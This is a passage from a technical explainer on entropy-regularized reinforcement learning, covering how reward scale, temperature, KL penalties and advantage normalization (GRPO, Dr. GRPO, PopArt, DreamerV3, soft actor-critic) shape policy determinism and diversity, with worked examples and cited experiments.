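exp(k r/α)^(1/1.2) = exp( (k/1.2) r/α ).

Yang and colleagues compared reheating with four alternatives. The first added an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 during training. The second kept training the collapsed model but sampled its practice answers at a temperature of 1.2. The third used entropy in calculating advantages, and the fourth varied the sampling temperature during training. Neither of these last two did better than reheating on average. The table shows average scores, in percent, over five sets of mathematics problems for plain DAPO, the first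 two alternatives and reheating.

| Method | 4B model, average attempt | 4B model, at least one of eight | 8B model, average attempt | 8B model, at least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 29.4 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.6 |
| With entropy bonus | 29.9 | 44.0 | 35.4 | 49.8 |
| With higher sampling temperature | 30.9 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 52.7 |
| With policy reheating | 31.5 | 46.1 | 36.6 | 54.7 |

Reheating gave the highest average in every column, but the differences were small. Three of the five sets were AIME competitions, where solving one more problem raises the score for eight attempts by 3.3 points.

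The entropy bonus raised the larger model's average accuracy per attempt but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts. If the bonus had preserved more useful methods, that share would probably have risen. This is weak evidence against assuming that stronger regularization always gives a wider range of successful solutions. But the share is only an indirect sign of variety, since a model can also raise it by using the same method more reliably.

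The evaluation would also have hidden much of the added randomness. At each step, the model sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 70 percent of the probability, so a token would always be chosen whether its probability was 99 or 98 percent. The improvement must come from steps where the model was less certain, or from what it learned after reheating.

Reheating can also only make an alternative more likely if the model still gives it some probability. It never changes the ranking of the tokens in the imitation target, and it raises a probability of one in a million only to about one in 100,000. In tests on a smaller model, the ten most likely tokens at each step stayed almost the same. An approach that the model had nearly stopped using may therefore remain very rare after reheating.

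### Constant entropy, similar pictures

In image models, policy entropy can be useless as a measure of variety. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied models that turn random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, the model computes where the picture should go next, and the software adds a fixed amount of random noise. From the viewpoint of reinforcement learning, each step is an action with a Gaussian distribution. Its entropy is

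(d/2) log(2πe s²),

where d is the number of dimensions and s is the standard deviation of the noise. Training changes the center of the distribution but has no effect on d or s, so the policy entropy always stays the same.

After training with a version of GRPO, an image model produced portraits that were more alike, and its pictures of living rooms also became more alike. Variation fell both in the pixels and in the features that the reward model used to judge the pictures.

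This can happen in a model with only one step. Suppose a "picture" is a single number, and the model starts from random noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The model outputs 1 if the noise is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the software then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Half the pictures are therefore near 1 and half are near −1. If training makes the model output 1 every time, the pictures near −1 disappear. The entropy of the finished pictures falls by almost exactly log 2, but the entropy of the step doesn't change. Even the entropy of the whole route, including the starting noise, stays constant, because different starting points now lead to the same kind of picture.

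An entropy bonus can't help in this case because it adds the same constant to every policy's score. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest expected reward, for any reward scale k and any positive temperature α. The usual relationship between k/α and determinism doesn't apply, and a small k doesn't protect against collapse.

Tan and colleagues propose measuring "perceptual entropy" instead. They convert the intermediate results to pictures and use a neural network to extract features that matter to human viewers. The measure is higher when the added noise causes larger differences in these features. They tested two ways of preserving perceptual variety, one of which includes this measure in the reward. Both methods improved the balance between quality and diversity on two image models. The result depends on the choice of network, since the measure excludes any difference that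 the network does not detect.

### When the usual means is blocked

Another way to test whether an agent has alternatives is to block its usual means. In the earlier example with four means worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, suppose the best means becomes worthless but the agent keeps following its old policy. The table shows what the theory predicts for α = 1, with rewards in the original units.

| k | Average reward before | Average reward after | Chance of trying another means in ten attempts |
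|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.39 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 72% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00004 | 0.05% |

A larger reward scale k gives a better result until something changes, and a worse one after that. At k = 20, the agent still has a good chance of finding an alternative if it can try several times, but at k = 100 it would almost always repeat the method that no longer works.

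In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained two agents to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot, one with an entropy bonus and one without, and added an obstacle only during testing. The agent without the bonus had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle. The agent with the bonus had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle because some of those routes were still open. It did not need to detect the obstacle or change its plan.

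In their analysis and experiments, this robustness appears only when the entropy coefficient is relatively large. Since the optimal policy depends only on the ratio k/α, scaling up the rewards without changing the coefficient should remove the robustness. Eysenbach and Levine also prove a robustness guarantee, under which a more random policy can tolerate larger changes to the environment.

Yu and colleagues built a similar test to find out which use of entropy matters. An agent had to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding two penalty zones. An L-shaped obstacle appeared only after training. Ordinary soft actor-critic, which uses entropy both in the value estimates and when updating the policy, averaged a return of 9.46 over 500 episodes. The version that uses entropy only when updating the policy averaged 9.68. The best possible return without the obstacle was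 about 10.3, so both agents coped well with the obstacle.

Counting future entropy as a reward was therefore unnecessary in this task. The experiment can't show that entropy itself was unnecessary, because both agents used it. Yu and colleagues sampled actions from the policies during the test. If they had always taken the mean action, as in the 2018 evaluations of soft actor-critic, each agent would have followed a fixed route from any given starting point.

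### Learning several solutions on purpose

An agent that randomizes every action may hesitate between routes or mix them. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead trained an agent to learn several separate solutions and follow one for a whole episode. They compare this to a person who remembers several paths through a forest, including slightly longer ones, and can take another if the shortest is closed.

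Their method is called SMERL, for structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a number z at random from a fixed set and keeps it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states that the agent visits. The agent gets a bonus of

log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. With five equally likely numbers, the bonus is log 5, or 1.61, if the discriminator is certain and correct. It is zero if the discriminator can only guess. The agent can therefore increase the bonus by visiting different states for different values of z.

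An agent could also collect this bonus by wandering to five useless places, so SMERL gives the bonus only when the policy's return is within ε of the best known return. The entropy bonus, by contrast, rewards randomness even when the agent performs badly. Kumar and colleagues estimate the best return by first training an ordinary soft actor-critic agent on the same task.

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on a simulated robot by adding an obstacle, applying a force to one of the joints, or disabling some of the motors. The agent tried each of its policies for one episode in the changed environment and kept the one with the highest return. They report that SMERL generalized to these changes better than earlier methods, including some designed for robustness. However, the agent needs a few trials after each change, so the method suits tasks where a failed attempt is acceptable.

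The reward scale affects SMERL differently from soft actor-critic, because ε is measured in units of reward. Suppose three routes have returns of 100, 95 and 80, and ε is 10. The first two routes qualify for the bonus. If a designer multiplies the rewards by 10 without changing ε, the returns become 1,000, 950 and 800, and only the first route qualifies. If the designer also multiplies ε by 10, the first two routes still qualify. The designer would also have to multiply the weight of the bonus by 10 to keep the bonus the same size relative to the rewards.

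### Tasks that need precision

The randomness that helps an agent get around an obstacle can make it fail at a delicate task. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* describes this as a tradeoff between robustness and optimality. The quadrotor experiment above is an example.

The optimal policy becomes more precise as the reward scale k increases. Suppose an action a can be any real number and its reward before scaling is −a², so the best action is 0. At temperature α, the optimal policy is a Gaussian centered on 0 with a variance of α/(2k). With α = 1, 11 percent of actions fall between −0.1 and 0.1 at k = 1, and 95 percent do at k = 200. If a robot had eight independent joints that each worked this way, k would have to be about 370 for all eight to be within this range 95 percent of the time.

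In this example, a larger reward scale makes the policy more precise without removing any useful alternatives, because there was only one good action. The same drop in entropy could also come from abandoning one of several good routes. Measuring action entropy would not distinguish these cases, but blocking a route would.

An entropy bonus can hurt performance for reasons other than imprecise actions. Yu and colleagues tested robot arms that had to push an object or pick it up and place it elsewhere. Ordinary soft actor-critic did much worse on both tasks than a version that left entropy out of the value estimates. Both versions still encouraged random actions when updating the policy, so the difference must come from treating future entropy as a reward. On one task, subtracting the average entropy bonus removed most of the disadvantage. Yu and colleagues suspect that the changing size of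 the bonus had made the values harder to learn.

The same problem appeared in navigation tasks with a safety limit, where the agent was allowed to break a rule only about once every 2,000 steps. After five million training steps on the object-pushing tasks, ordinary soft actor-critic still exceeded the limit, but both modified versions were within it.

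## Do training systems cancel the size of the reward?

The effects described so far depend on multiplying the rewards while the rest of the training algorithm stays the same. But many algorithms automatically rescale rewards or adjust the temperature to match them, because reward sizes vary arbitrarily between tasks and designers don't want to retune their settings for each one. With several of these algorithms, multiplying every reward by 100 produces the same policy.

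### Tuning the temperature to an entropy target

The first version of soft actor-critic needed a suitable reward scale for each task. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) replaces the fixed temperature with a target. The agent maximizes its expected return on the condition that its entropy, averaged over the states it visits, is at least H₀. The temperature α becomes the Lagrange multiplier of this condition, and the algorithm adjusts it by gradient descent on

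E[ α ( −log π(a|s) − H₀ ) ].

The average of −log π is the entropy, so α rises when entropy is below the target and falls when it is above.

The reward scale k multiplies the return but does not affect the condition, so the same policy is best for every k. To keep that policy, α must grow in proportion to k. For a single choice, entropy depends only on k/α and falls as this ratio rises, so only one ratio produces the target entropy. In the earlier example with four means worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, a target of 0.848 nats requires k/α = 5. The temperature therefore settles at 0.2 for k = 1, 2 for k = 10 and 20 for k = 100, and the agent picks the best means 59 percent of the time in all three cases.

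For continuous actions, designers often set the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions, or −1 nat per dimension. A uniform distribution with an entropy of −1 nat has a width of 0.37, about 18 percent of the range from −1 to 1.

The target applies only to average entropy, so the policy can be more random in some states than in others. Suppose an agent spends equal time in two rooms, each with two options whose values differ by 1, and the target is 0.5 nats. The agent picks the better option 80 percent of the time in both rooms. If the designer multiplies only the second room's rewards by 10, α rises from 0.72 to about 4.4, and the agent picks the better option 91 percent of the time in the second room but only 56 percent in the first. So although automatic tuning cancels a multiplier on all rewards, scaling up only some of them makes the agent more random elsewhere.

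The cancellation also takes time. If rewards suddenly increase during training, the policy becomes more deterministic until α catches up.

### Clipping rewards and rescaling values

DQN, an algorithm that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but DQN counted it as 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). An agent trained this way maximizes how often it earns rewards instead of how much it earns, which can lead to qualitatively different behavior.

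Clipping can reverse the usual effect of reward scale, so that larger rewards make the policy less deterministic. DQN has no entropy bonus, but suppose an agent with α = 0.2 clips its rewards the same way and chooses among the same four means. At k = 1, clipping changes nothing, and the effective number of means is 2.33. At k = 20, the first three rewards all exceed 1, so clipping makes them equal and the effective number rises to 3.04.

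Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt as a replacement for clipping. It normalizes the targets that the value network learns to predict. For each new target Y, it updates two running averages with a step size b:

μ ← (1 − b)μ + bY,

ν ← (1 − b)ν + bY².

The network learns to predict (Y − μ)/σ, where σ² = ν − μ². Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay exactly the same.

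If all rewards become ten times larger, PopArt's μ and σ eventually do too, and the normalized targets return to their previous size. This makes learning more stable, because without normalization, doubling the targets doubles the updates to the last layer and quadruples the updates to the layers below. But a predicted value of 9 still becomes 90 in the original units, so PopArt by itself does not change what the agent is trying to maximize.

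For an agent with an entropy bonus, the effect of k remains if the policy update uses values in their original units, but cancels if it uses normalized values. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) also used an automatic search to tune the weight of the entropy bonus, which could offset a change in reward scale as well.

### Normalizing advantages and returns

Many implementations of PPO normalize the advantages in each batch of training data:

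Â = (A − mean(A)) / std(A).

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes advantage normalization as a common trick. It subtracts the mean of the advantages from each advantage and divides the result by their standard deviation. Multiplying the rewards by k multiplies the advantages, their mean and their standard deviation by k, so k cancels. An entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient c therefore has the same weight relative to the normalized advantages at every reward scale.

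This normalization can remove the value gap as well. Suppose the whole batch comes from one state with two options, and the agent picks the better one with probability p. If their values differ by g, the standard deviation of the advantages is kg√(p(1 − p)), so the normalized advantages differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). Neither k nor g remains. The entropy bonus can balance this difference only if

c log(p/(1 − p)) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

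This equation has no solution for c below about 1.5. With a smaller coefficient, training pushes the agent toward the better option until it almost never picks the other, even if the two are nearly tied. The effect is usually weaker in real tasks because their batches contain many states and noisy advantages, but the size of the rewards still cancels.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, criticize advantage normalization for fixing the emphasis on reward relative to entropy, whether or not any rewards are within reach. If rewards are rare, it can also amplify noise until the noise outweighs the entropy bonus. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, learns a model of its environment and practices in it. It divides the difference between each return and its predicted value by

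max(1, S),

where S is a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns. The entropy coefficient is always 0.0003.

DreamerV3 cancels k only once S reaches 1. If S is 0.1 at k = 1, raising k to 10 brings S to 1 and makes the reward ten times as important relative to entropy. Raising k further has no effect. At any k above 10, two actions whose returns differ by one thousandth of S have log-odds of 0.001/0.0003, or 3.3, so the agent prefers the better one by about 28 to 1.

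Hafner and colleagues used one set of settings for more than 150 tasks. They also tried advantage normalization and entropy targets, but found no settings for either that were stable across tasks.

### How GRPO replaces the size of the reward

GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), normalizes the rewards for each prompt separately. The model generates a group of answers with rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, and answer i gets the advantage

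Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

Suppose two out of eight answers are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58. If a correct answer earns 100 points, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 43.3, so the advantages are the same.

In general, if correct answers earn k, wrong ones earn nothing and a share p of the group is correct, the mean is kp and the standard deviation is k√(p(1 − p)). The advantage of a correct answer is therefore

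k(1 − p) / ( k√(p(1 − p)) ) = √((1 − p)/p).

| Success rate | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.95 | −0.10 | 10.05 |
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3.00 | 3.33 |

With the division, the difference in the last column depends on the success rate instead of the size of the reward. Without it, the difference would be k at every success rate. GRPO therefore trains the model as if a correct answer were worth about 10 points on a prompt it solves 1 percent of the time, and 2 points on one it solves half the time.

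Since each prompt has its own group, a designer can't make one problem more important by multiplying its rewards. Normalizing over a whole batch would preserve these differences. Small differences within a group also become large. If half the answers to a prompt earn 0.90 and the other half 0.91, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as for rewards of 0 and 1. However, k cancels only if it multiplies the whole reward. If the reward adds points for correctness to points for formatting, multiplying only one part can still change which answers have the highest advantages.

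When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy, regardless of k. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates that this would happen to 44 percent of groups of eight answers on a large set of mathematics problems. DAPO discards such groups and samples more.

Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives very easy and very hard questions more weight. On the problems Bay and Yearick examined, such questions would account for 24.7 percent of the total gradient with the division and 13.9 percent without it. The alternative from Liu and colleagues, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but skips this division. It also removes a division by answer length, which penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. With right-or-wrong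 rewards, the advantages become k(1 − p) for right answers and −kp for wrong ones, so the reward scale matters again.

The division may make little difference to accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. Two runs with Dr. GRPO reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent accuracy, and a single run with the standard method reached 52.6 percent. Dr. GRPO's average gain of about 1 point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between its two runs. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it could have missed a difference in the variety of answers.

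### Where the penalty goes

For a regularized agent, the order of operations matters. Language model training with PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain. The reward for an answer y is then

kR(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ),

and any later normalization divides both terms by the same number. The ratio k/β stays the same, and so does the policy at which the two terms balance.

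GRPO instead normalizes the reward before adding the KL penalty to the loss. This normalization removes the reward scale k but leaves the penalty coefficient β unchanged, so scaling up the rewards no longer weakens the penalty.

Suppose a model gives one-token answers, the reference policy is correct half the time, and β = 0.1. With very large groups and exact gradients, the share of wrong answers at equilibrium would be as follows.

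| Penalty | Division by the standard deviation | Wrong answers at k = 1 | Wrong answers at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | Yes | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| In the loss | Yes | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| In the loss | No | 4.8% | 0.5% |

The reward scale cancels only in the second case. In the first case, the combined reward is the same for every answer when the policy is at the point of balance, so its standard deviation is zero there and close to zero nearby. Dividing by such a small number could make training oscillate around that policy instead of settling on it.

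The percentages also differ because moving the penalty into the loss changes its form. Training software usually treats the sampled answers as fixed when it differentiates a penalty in the loss, so it omits part of the true gradient. Shah and colleagues show that GRPO's usual estimate of the KL divergence produces a biased gradient when used this way. For a single choice, their formula reduces to the gradient of the reversed divergence, D(π_ref‖π). As described earlier, penalizing this divergence keeps inferior options in use for longer.

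A simpler estimate of the KL penalty, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), gives the correct gradient when it is part of the reward. If it is added to the loss instead, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect and the ratio k/β no longer describes the balance between reward and penalty.

Shah and colleagues trained two language models with several combinations of estimate and placement. With the log-ratio as the estimate, training was stable when it was placed in the reward but sometimes unstable when it was placed in the loss. With GRPO's usual estimate, training collapsed when it was placed in the reward and was stable when it was placed in the loss. Overall, correct gradients produced better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. These runs didn't test the effect of the division, because they used leave-one-out advantages, which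 compare each answer with the average of the others. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that leave-one-out advantages equal Dr. GRPO's advantages up to a constant factor.

### Larger rewards as a higher learning rate

Without a regularizer, there is no randomness bonus or penalty for k to outweigh. Under plain gradient ascent with learning rate η, each step changes the model's parameters θ by

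ηk ∇J(θ).

Multiplying the rewards by 10 therefore has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 10. This can still matter, because steps that are too large can destabilize training or make the policy settle on one option too early.

Adam, a widely used optimizer, cancels most of this effect too. It divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. For a parameter whose gradient is constantly g at k = 1, the step is

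η kg / ( k|g| + ε ),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If g and ε are both 0.001, the step is 0.5η at k = 1, 0.91η at k = 10 and 0.99η at k = 100. A hundredfold increase in the rewards only doubles the step. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found signs of this in Atari games, where Adam seemed to neutralize many differences in scale.

Adam can't cancel the reward scale k when an entropy bonus is added outside the reward. The gradient is then k∇J + α∇H, where α is the entropy coefficient, so increasing k changes the gradient's direction as well as its length. Multiplying k and α by the same number changes only the length, and Adam removes most of that change.

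### A temperature based on disagreement

Soft actor-critic uses a fixed entropy target. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, proposes a temperature that depends on how much the value estimates from different training runs disagree. This is meant to make separate runs produce similar policies, but it also cancels the reward scale over a certain range.

Suppose two runs' estimates of the action values in a state differ by at most Δ. The log-probability of an action under the exponential policy is (Q − V)/α. Q and V each differ by at most Δ between the runs, so the log-probabilities differ by at most 2Δ/α. If the designer chooses a number κ and sets α = Δ/κ, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 2κ.

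One run doesn't have access to another's estimates, so the practical version, called QED, uses the two value networks that soft actor-critic already trains. In each state, it samples several actions, measures how much the networks disagree about each one, and takes a high but not extreme value of these disagreements. It divides this value by a constant and by the number of action dimensions to get the temperature α. The ordinary entropy-target method sets the minimum temperature, and the designer sets the maximum.

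Multiplying the rewards by k eventually multiplies the value estimates, the disagreement and α by k. The minimum α also grows with k, but the maximum is fixed, so the scale effect returns once α reaches it. If α is 0.5 at k = 1 and the maximum is 5, then k/α stays at 2 until k reaches 10. At k = 100, α is still 5, so k/α is 20.

In tests on 18 simulated control tasks with ten runs each, QED reduced the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude with similar returns. Reducing the divergence further lowered the return by about 5 percent with one base algorithm and more than 10 percent with the other. In one task, a simulated cheetah learned three different ways to start running in three ordinary runs, while all the QED runs shown began with the same wide jump. A designer who trains many agents to collect different solutions could therefore lose some of them with QED, even though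 its higher temperature makes each agent's actions more random.

### Which methods keep the scale effect

The reward scale still affects how random the final policy is in algorithms that use unnormalized rewards and a fixed temperature, such as soft Q-learning and the first version of soft actor-critic. It also does so in PPO with the KL penalty in the reward, even if the algorithm normalizes the advantages afterward, and in leave-one-out training with an effective KL penalty. In DreamerV3, the scale affects randomness only for small returns, and in QED, only once the temperature has reached its maximum.

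Most recent open recipes for training language models do not preserve the size of the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that PPO and GRPO dominate current practice. *MiniOpt* (2026) and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describe GRPO in its original form, with the division by the standard deviation and the KL penalty in the loss. Three other papers keep the division but omit the penalty: *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) to simplify training and save memory, *AgentMath* (2025) to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Some of these recipes add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so k could still matter if the rewards were extremely small.

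In Dr. GRPO, the advantages scale with k again, but Liu and colleagues also set β to zero. They argue that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a program that checks answers stays accurate however far the model moves from the reference. Without the penalty, a larger k only acts like a higher learning rate. A developer who wanted the reward scale to affect determinism would have to drop the division and restore a working KL penalty or entropy bonus. Commercial developers may use different recipes, but with any of these open ones, multiplying all the rewards by 100 should have little direct effect on how deterministic the trained model becomes.

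## When do higher stakes act like larger rewards?

People call a task high-stakes if success would bring a large benefit, if a mistake would do serious harm, or simply if someone says it matters. Only some of these kinds of stakes affect an entropy-regularized agent the way multiplying its rewards would. The predictions below assume a fixed temperature α and a training algorithm that does not rescale the rewards.

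### A prize and three ways to win it

Suppose an agent earns V points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It can choose among three methods, which succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The temperature α is 1. Each method's expected reward is its success probability times V, so the log-odds of choosing the best method over the second-best are 0.05V, and the log-odds of choosing it over the worst are 0.35V.

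| V | Means that succeeds 95% of the time | 90% | 60% | Effective number of means | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 36% | 27% | 2.97 | 84% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 2% | 2.10 | 93% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.7% | <0.001% | 1.04 | 95% |

Raising V from 10 to 100 increases the overall chance of success by only about 2.5 percentage points, but it makes the agent almost stop using a method that works 90% of the time.

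Raising the parcel robot's prize at the dock from 10 to 100 had no such effect, because every route was certain to reach the dock. A larger prize widens the gap in value between options only if they differ in their chance of winning it.

If the second means also succeeded 95 percent of the time, the agent would use the two best means equally often at every V. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves more generally that, under exponential policies, every option tied for best gains probability as choices become more sensitive to value.

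But a real agent has to estimate the success probabilities from experience, and V also multiplies its errors. If it tries each of the two tied means 400 times, the observed success rates will typically differ by about 0.015. If the agent treats this difference as real, its log-odds of choosing the means that happened to do better are about 1.5 at V = 100, so it chooses that means roughly 82% of the time. At V = 1,000 the log-odds are about 15, so it almost always chooses that means.

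### Five meanings of "higher stakes"

V is the only reward in this example, so raising it multiplies every reward. This is no longer true once there is a second reward that doesn't depend on V. Suppose the agent chooses between a reliable means that succeeds 95 percent of the time and a quick one that succeeds 90 percent of the time but always earns 2 extra points for the time it saves. At V = 10, the reliable means is worth 9.5 points and the quick one 11, so the agent picks the reliable one 18 percent of the time.

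If the designer multiplies all training rewards by 10, the two means are worth 95 and 110 points, and the agent picks the quick one almost every time. A larger reward scale makes the agent more likely to choose whichever means was already better.

A designer can also widen the value gap in a single state. If success is worth 100 points there and 10 elsewhere, and the extra 2 points stay the same, the reliable means is worth 95 in that state and the quick one 92, so the agent picks the reliable means 95 percent of the time there and 18 percent elsewhere. In a longer task it would also visit the state more often, because success there is worth more.

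Adding 90 points to every outcome, whether the agent succeeds or fails and whatever means it uses, does not change the policy because the gaps between outcomes stay the same. This holds only if the agent receives the bonus once and at the same time on every route, since a bonus at every step can favor longer episodes, as shown earlier.

The last change to the rewards is a loss of L points for failure. A means that succeeds with probability q is then worth

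qV − (1 − q)L = q(V + L) − L.

The final term is the same for all means, so a loss of L for failure has the same effect on the policy as adding L to the prize. With V = 10 and L = 90, the reliable means is worth 5 points and the quick one 2, and the agent picks the reliable one 95 percent of the time. As L rises to 90, the choice becomes more random until L = 30, where the two means are equally good, and less random after that. If all the available means fail equally often, the size of the loss has no effect on the choice between them.

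Finally, "higher stakes" can mean that someone tells a trained agent that a task is important, which does not change any reward. The table compares all five meanings, starting from V = 10.

| Meaning of "higher stakes" | Effect on value gaps | Most reliable of the three means | Reliable means instead of the quick one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 61% | 18% |
| All training rewards multiplied by 10 | Ten times as wide in every state | 99% | <0.001% |
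| Prize of 100 in one state only | Different in that state only | 99% there, 61% elsewhere | 95% there, 18% elsewhere |
| 90 points added to every outcome | None | 61% | 18% |
| Loss of 90 for failure | Shifted toward means that fail less often | 99% | 95% |
| Importance stated to a finished agent | None | Depends on training | Depends on training |

In the last column, multiplying the rewards and adding a loss for failure both make the agent more deterministic, but they lead it to opposite choices. Knowing that the stakes are higher is therefore not enough to predict which means an agent will choose.

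### What a finished agent can respond to

The trade-off between reward and entropy happens during training, which leaves the agent with fixed parameters. The trained agent uses these parameters to compute action probabilities from its input alone. Neither the reward scale k nor the temperature α appears in this calculation, so the agent cannot repeat the trade-off for a more important task. It can respond to the stakes only if a feature of its input indicates them and training has linked that feature to different behavior.

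In the example with three means, suppose V is 1 in half of the training episodes and 100 in the other half. If the input includes V, the best policy uses the most reliable means 38 percent of the time when V is 1 and 99 percent of the time when V is 100. If the input does not include V, only its average of 50.5 matters, and the best policy uses that means 93 percent of the time in every episode. An agent trained without V would not switch to the 38 and 99 percent policies if it were told V after training.

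With GRPO, even a visible V would have no direct effect, because the algorithm standardizes the rewards separately for each prompt.

A sentence such as "this decision is extremely important" is also only part of the input. It should make choices less random if similar sentences appeared during training in states with large gaps in value between actions. If they appeared mostly with difficult questions that had several good answers, it could make choices more random. A language model has also learned from human writing, in which people discuss important decisions in a particular tone.

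Some evidence suggests that language models represent stakes internally. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) identifies a direction in a model's activations that is linked to high-stakes prompts. Adding this direction while the model answered a low-stakes question produced more disclaimers and more words like "carefully". Subtracting it on high-stakes questions made the answers more direct. The paper presents this as early work, and a change in tone does not show whether repeated answers to the same question become more alike.

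### Critical states

Differences in stakes between states can help people decide when to trust a robot. An autonomous car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without consequences, but it has to brake at once if the car in front does. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call a state critical if the robot's choice of action there matters a great deal. They propose showing people how a robot acts in its critical states, instead of just telling them how often it succeeds.

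One way to find these states is to look for low entropy. A state s is critical if

H(π(·|s)) < t,

where t is a threshold. This would not work well for an agent that maximizes only reward, because its policy may be nearly deterministic everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with soft actor-critic, whose entropy bonus keeps actions random where they make little difference. Haarnoja and colleagues chose an average entropy target for a similar reason: they wanted the policy to stay more deterministic where good and bad actions clearly differ.

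The other method uses the agent's value estimates. A state is critical if the best action is worth more than the average action by at least some threshold:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/n) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t.

Huang and colleagues found the value-based method more reliable in practice. A policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting features of the environment. For example, if the software clips actions at a limit, the policy can vary its actions beyond that limit without changing what the robot does.

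The two methods can also disagree when the policy is exactly optimal. Suppose a car can avoid a crash by swerving left or right, which are equally good, while driving straight loses 100 points. At α = 1, the car swerves each way half the time, so the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. With an entropy threshold of 0.3, the state would not count as critical. But the best action is worth about 33 points more than the average one, so the value-based method would easily detect it. The entropy method can miss dangerous states that have several good actions, because low entropy indicates that a single action is clearly best.

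Reward scale affects the entropy method too. Consider two states with two actions each, where the value gaps are 0.1 and 3. At k = 1 and α = 1, their entropies are 0.69 and 0.19 nats, so only the second state is critical under the same threshold. At k = 50, the first state's entropy is 0.04, and both states are critical even though nothing about the task has changed except its units. (The value-based threshold has to grow in proportion to k for the same reason.)

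A strong preference can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues showed 72 participants states selected from policies for the video game Pong. Participants who saw a policy choose the wrong action in a supposedly critical state trusted it significantly less than those who saw only correct choices. Low entropy shows where a policy strongly prefers an action, but people still have to judge whether the preference makes sense.

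### Telling language models that more is at stake

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether language-model agents vary their choices less when told that more is at stake. Such a test would involve asking a model the same question many times in separate conversations, changing only the stated stakes, and measuring the entropy of the answers. Several experiments come close to this design, but they show no general trend toward more deterministic choices at higher stakes.

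In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a game in which one player, Row, does better by matching the opponent's choice. Row earns m times a base prize if both players choose the first option; twice the base prize if both choose the second; and the base prize if they choose differently. In equilibrium, Row should choose each option half the time for every m, so that the opponent cannot profit from a predictable pattern.

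Multiplying all the prizes by 10 moved no model's average choices by more than 4.4 percentage points. But increasing m, which widens the gap between the options relative to the base prize, had a large effect. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose the first option in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies at m = 8. Against an opponent who chose at random, this option would earn 4.5 times the base prize and the other 1.5 times.

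The small effect of the overall scale is not conclusive, because Foster's averages combine prompts that present the options in different orders. At m = 2, where neither option has an advantage, the models chose whichever option came first in at least 96 percent of replies. Their average choices were close to 50/50 only because Foster varied the order. Higher prizes could not have made such predictable answers much more predictable. The models also differed from an entropy-regularized optimum, which would choose tied options equally often.

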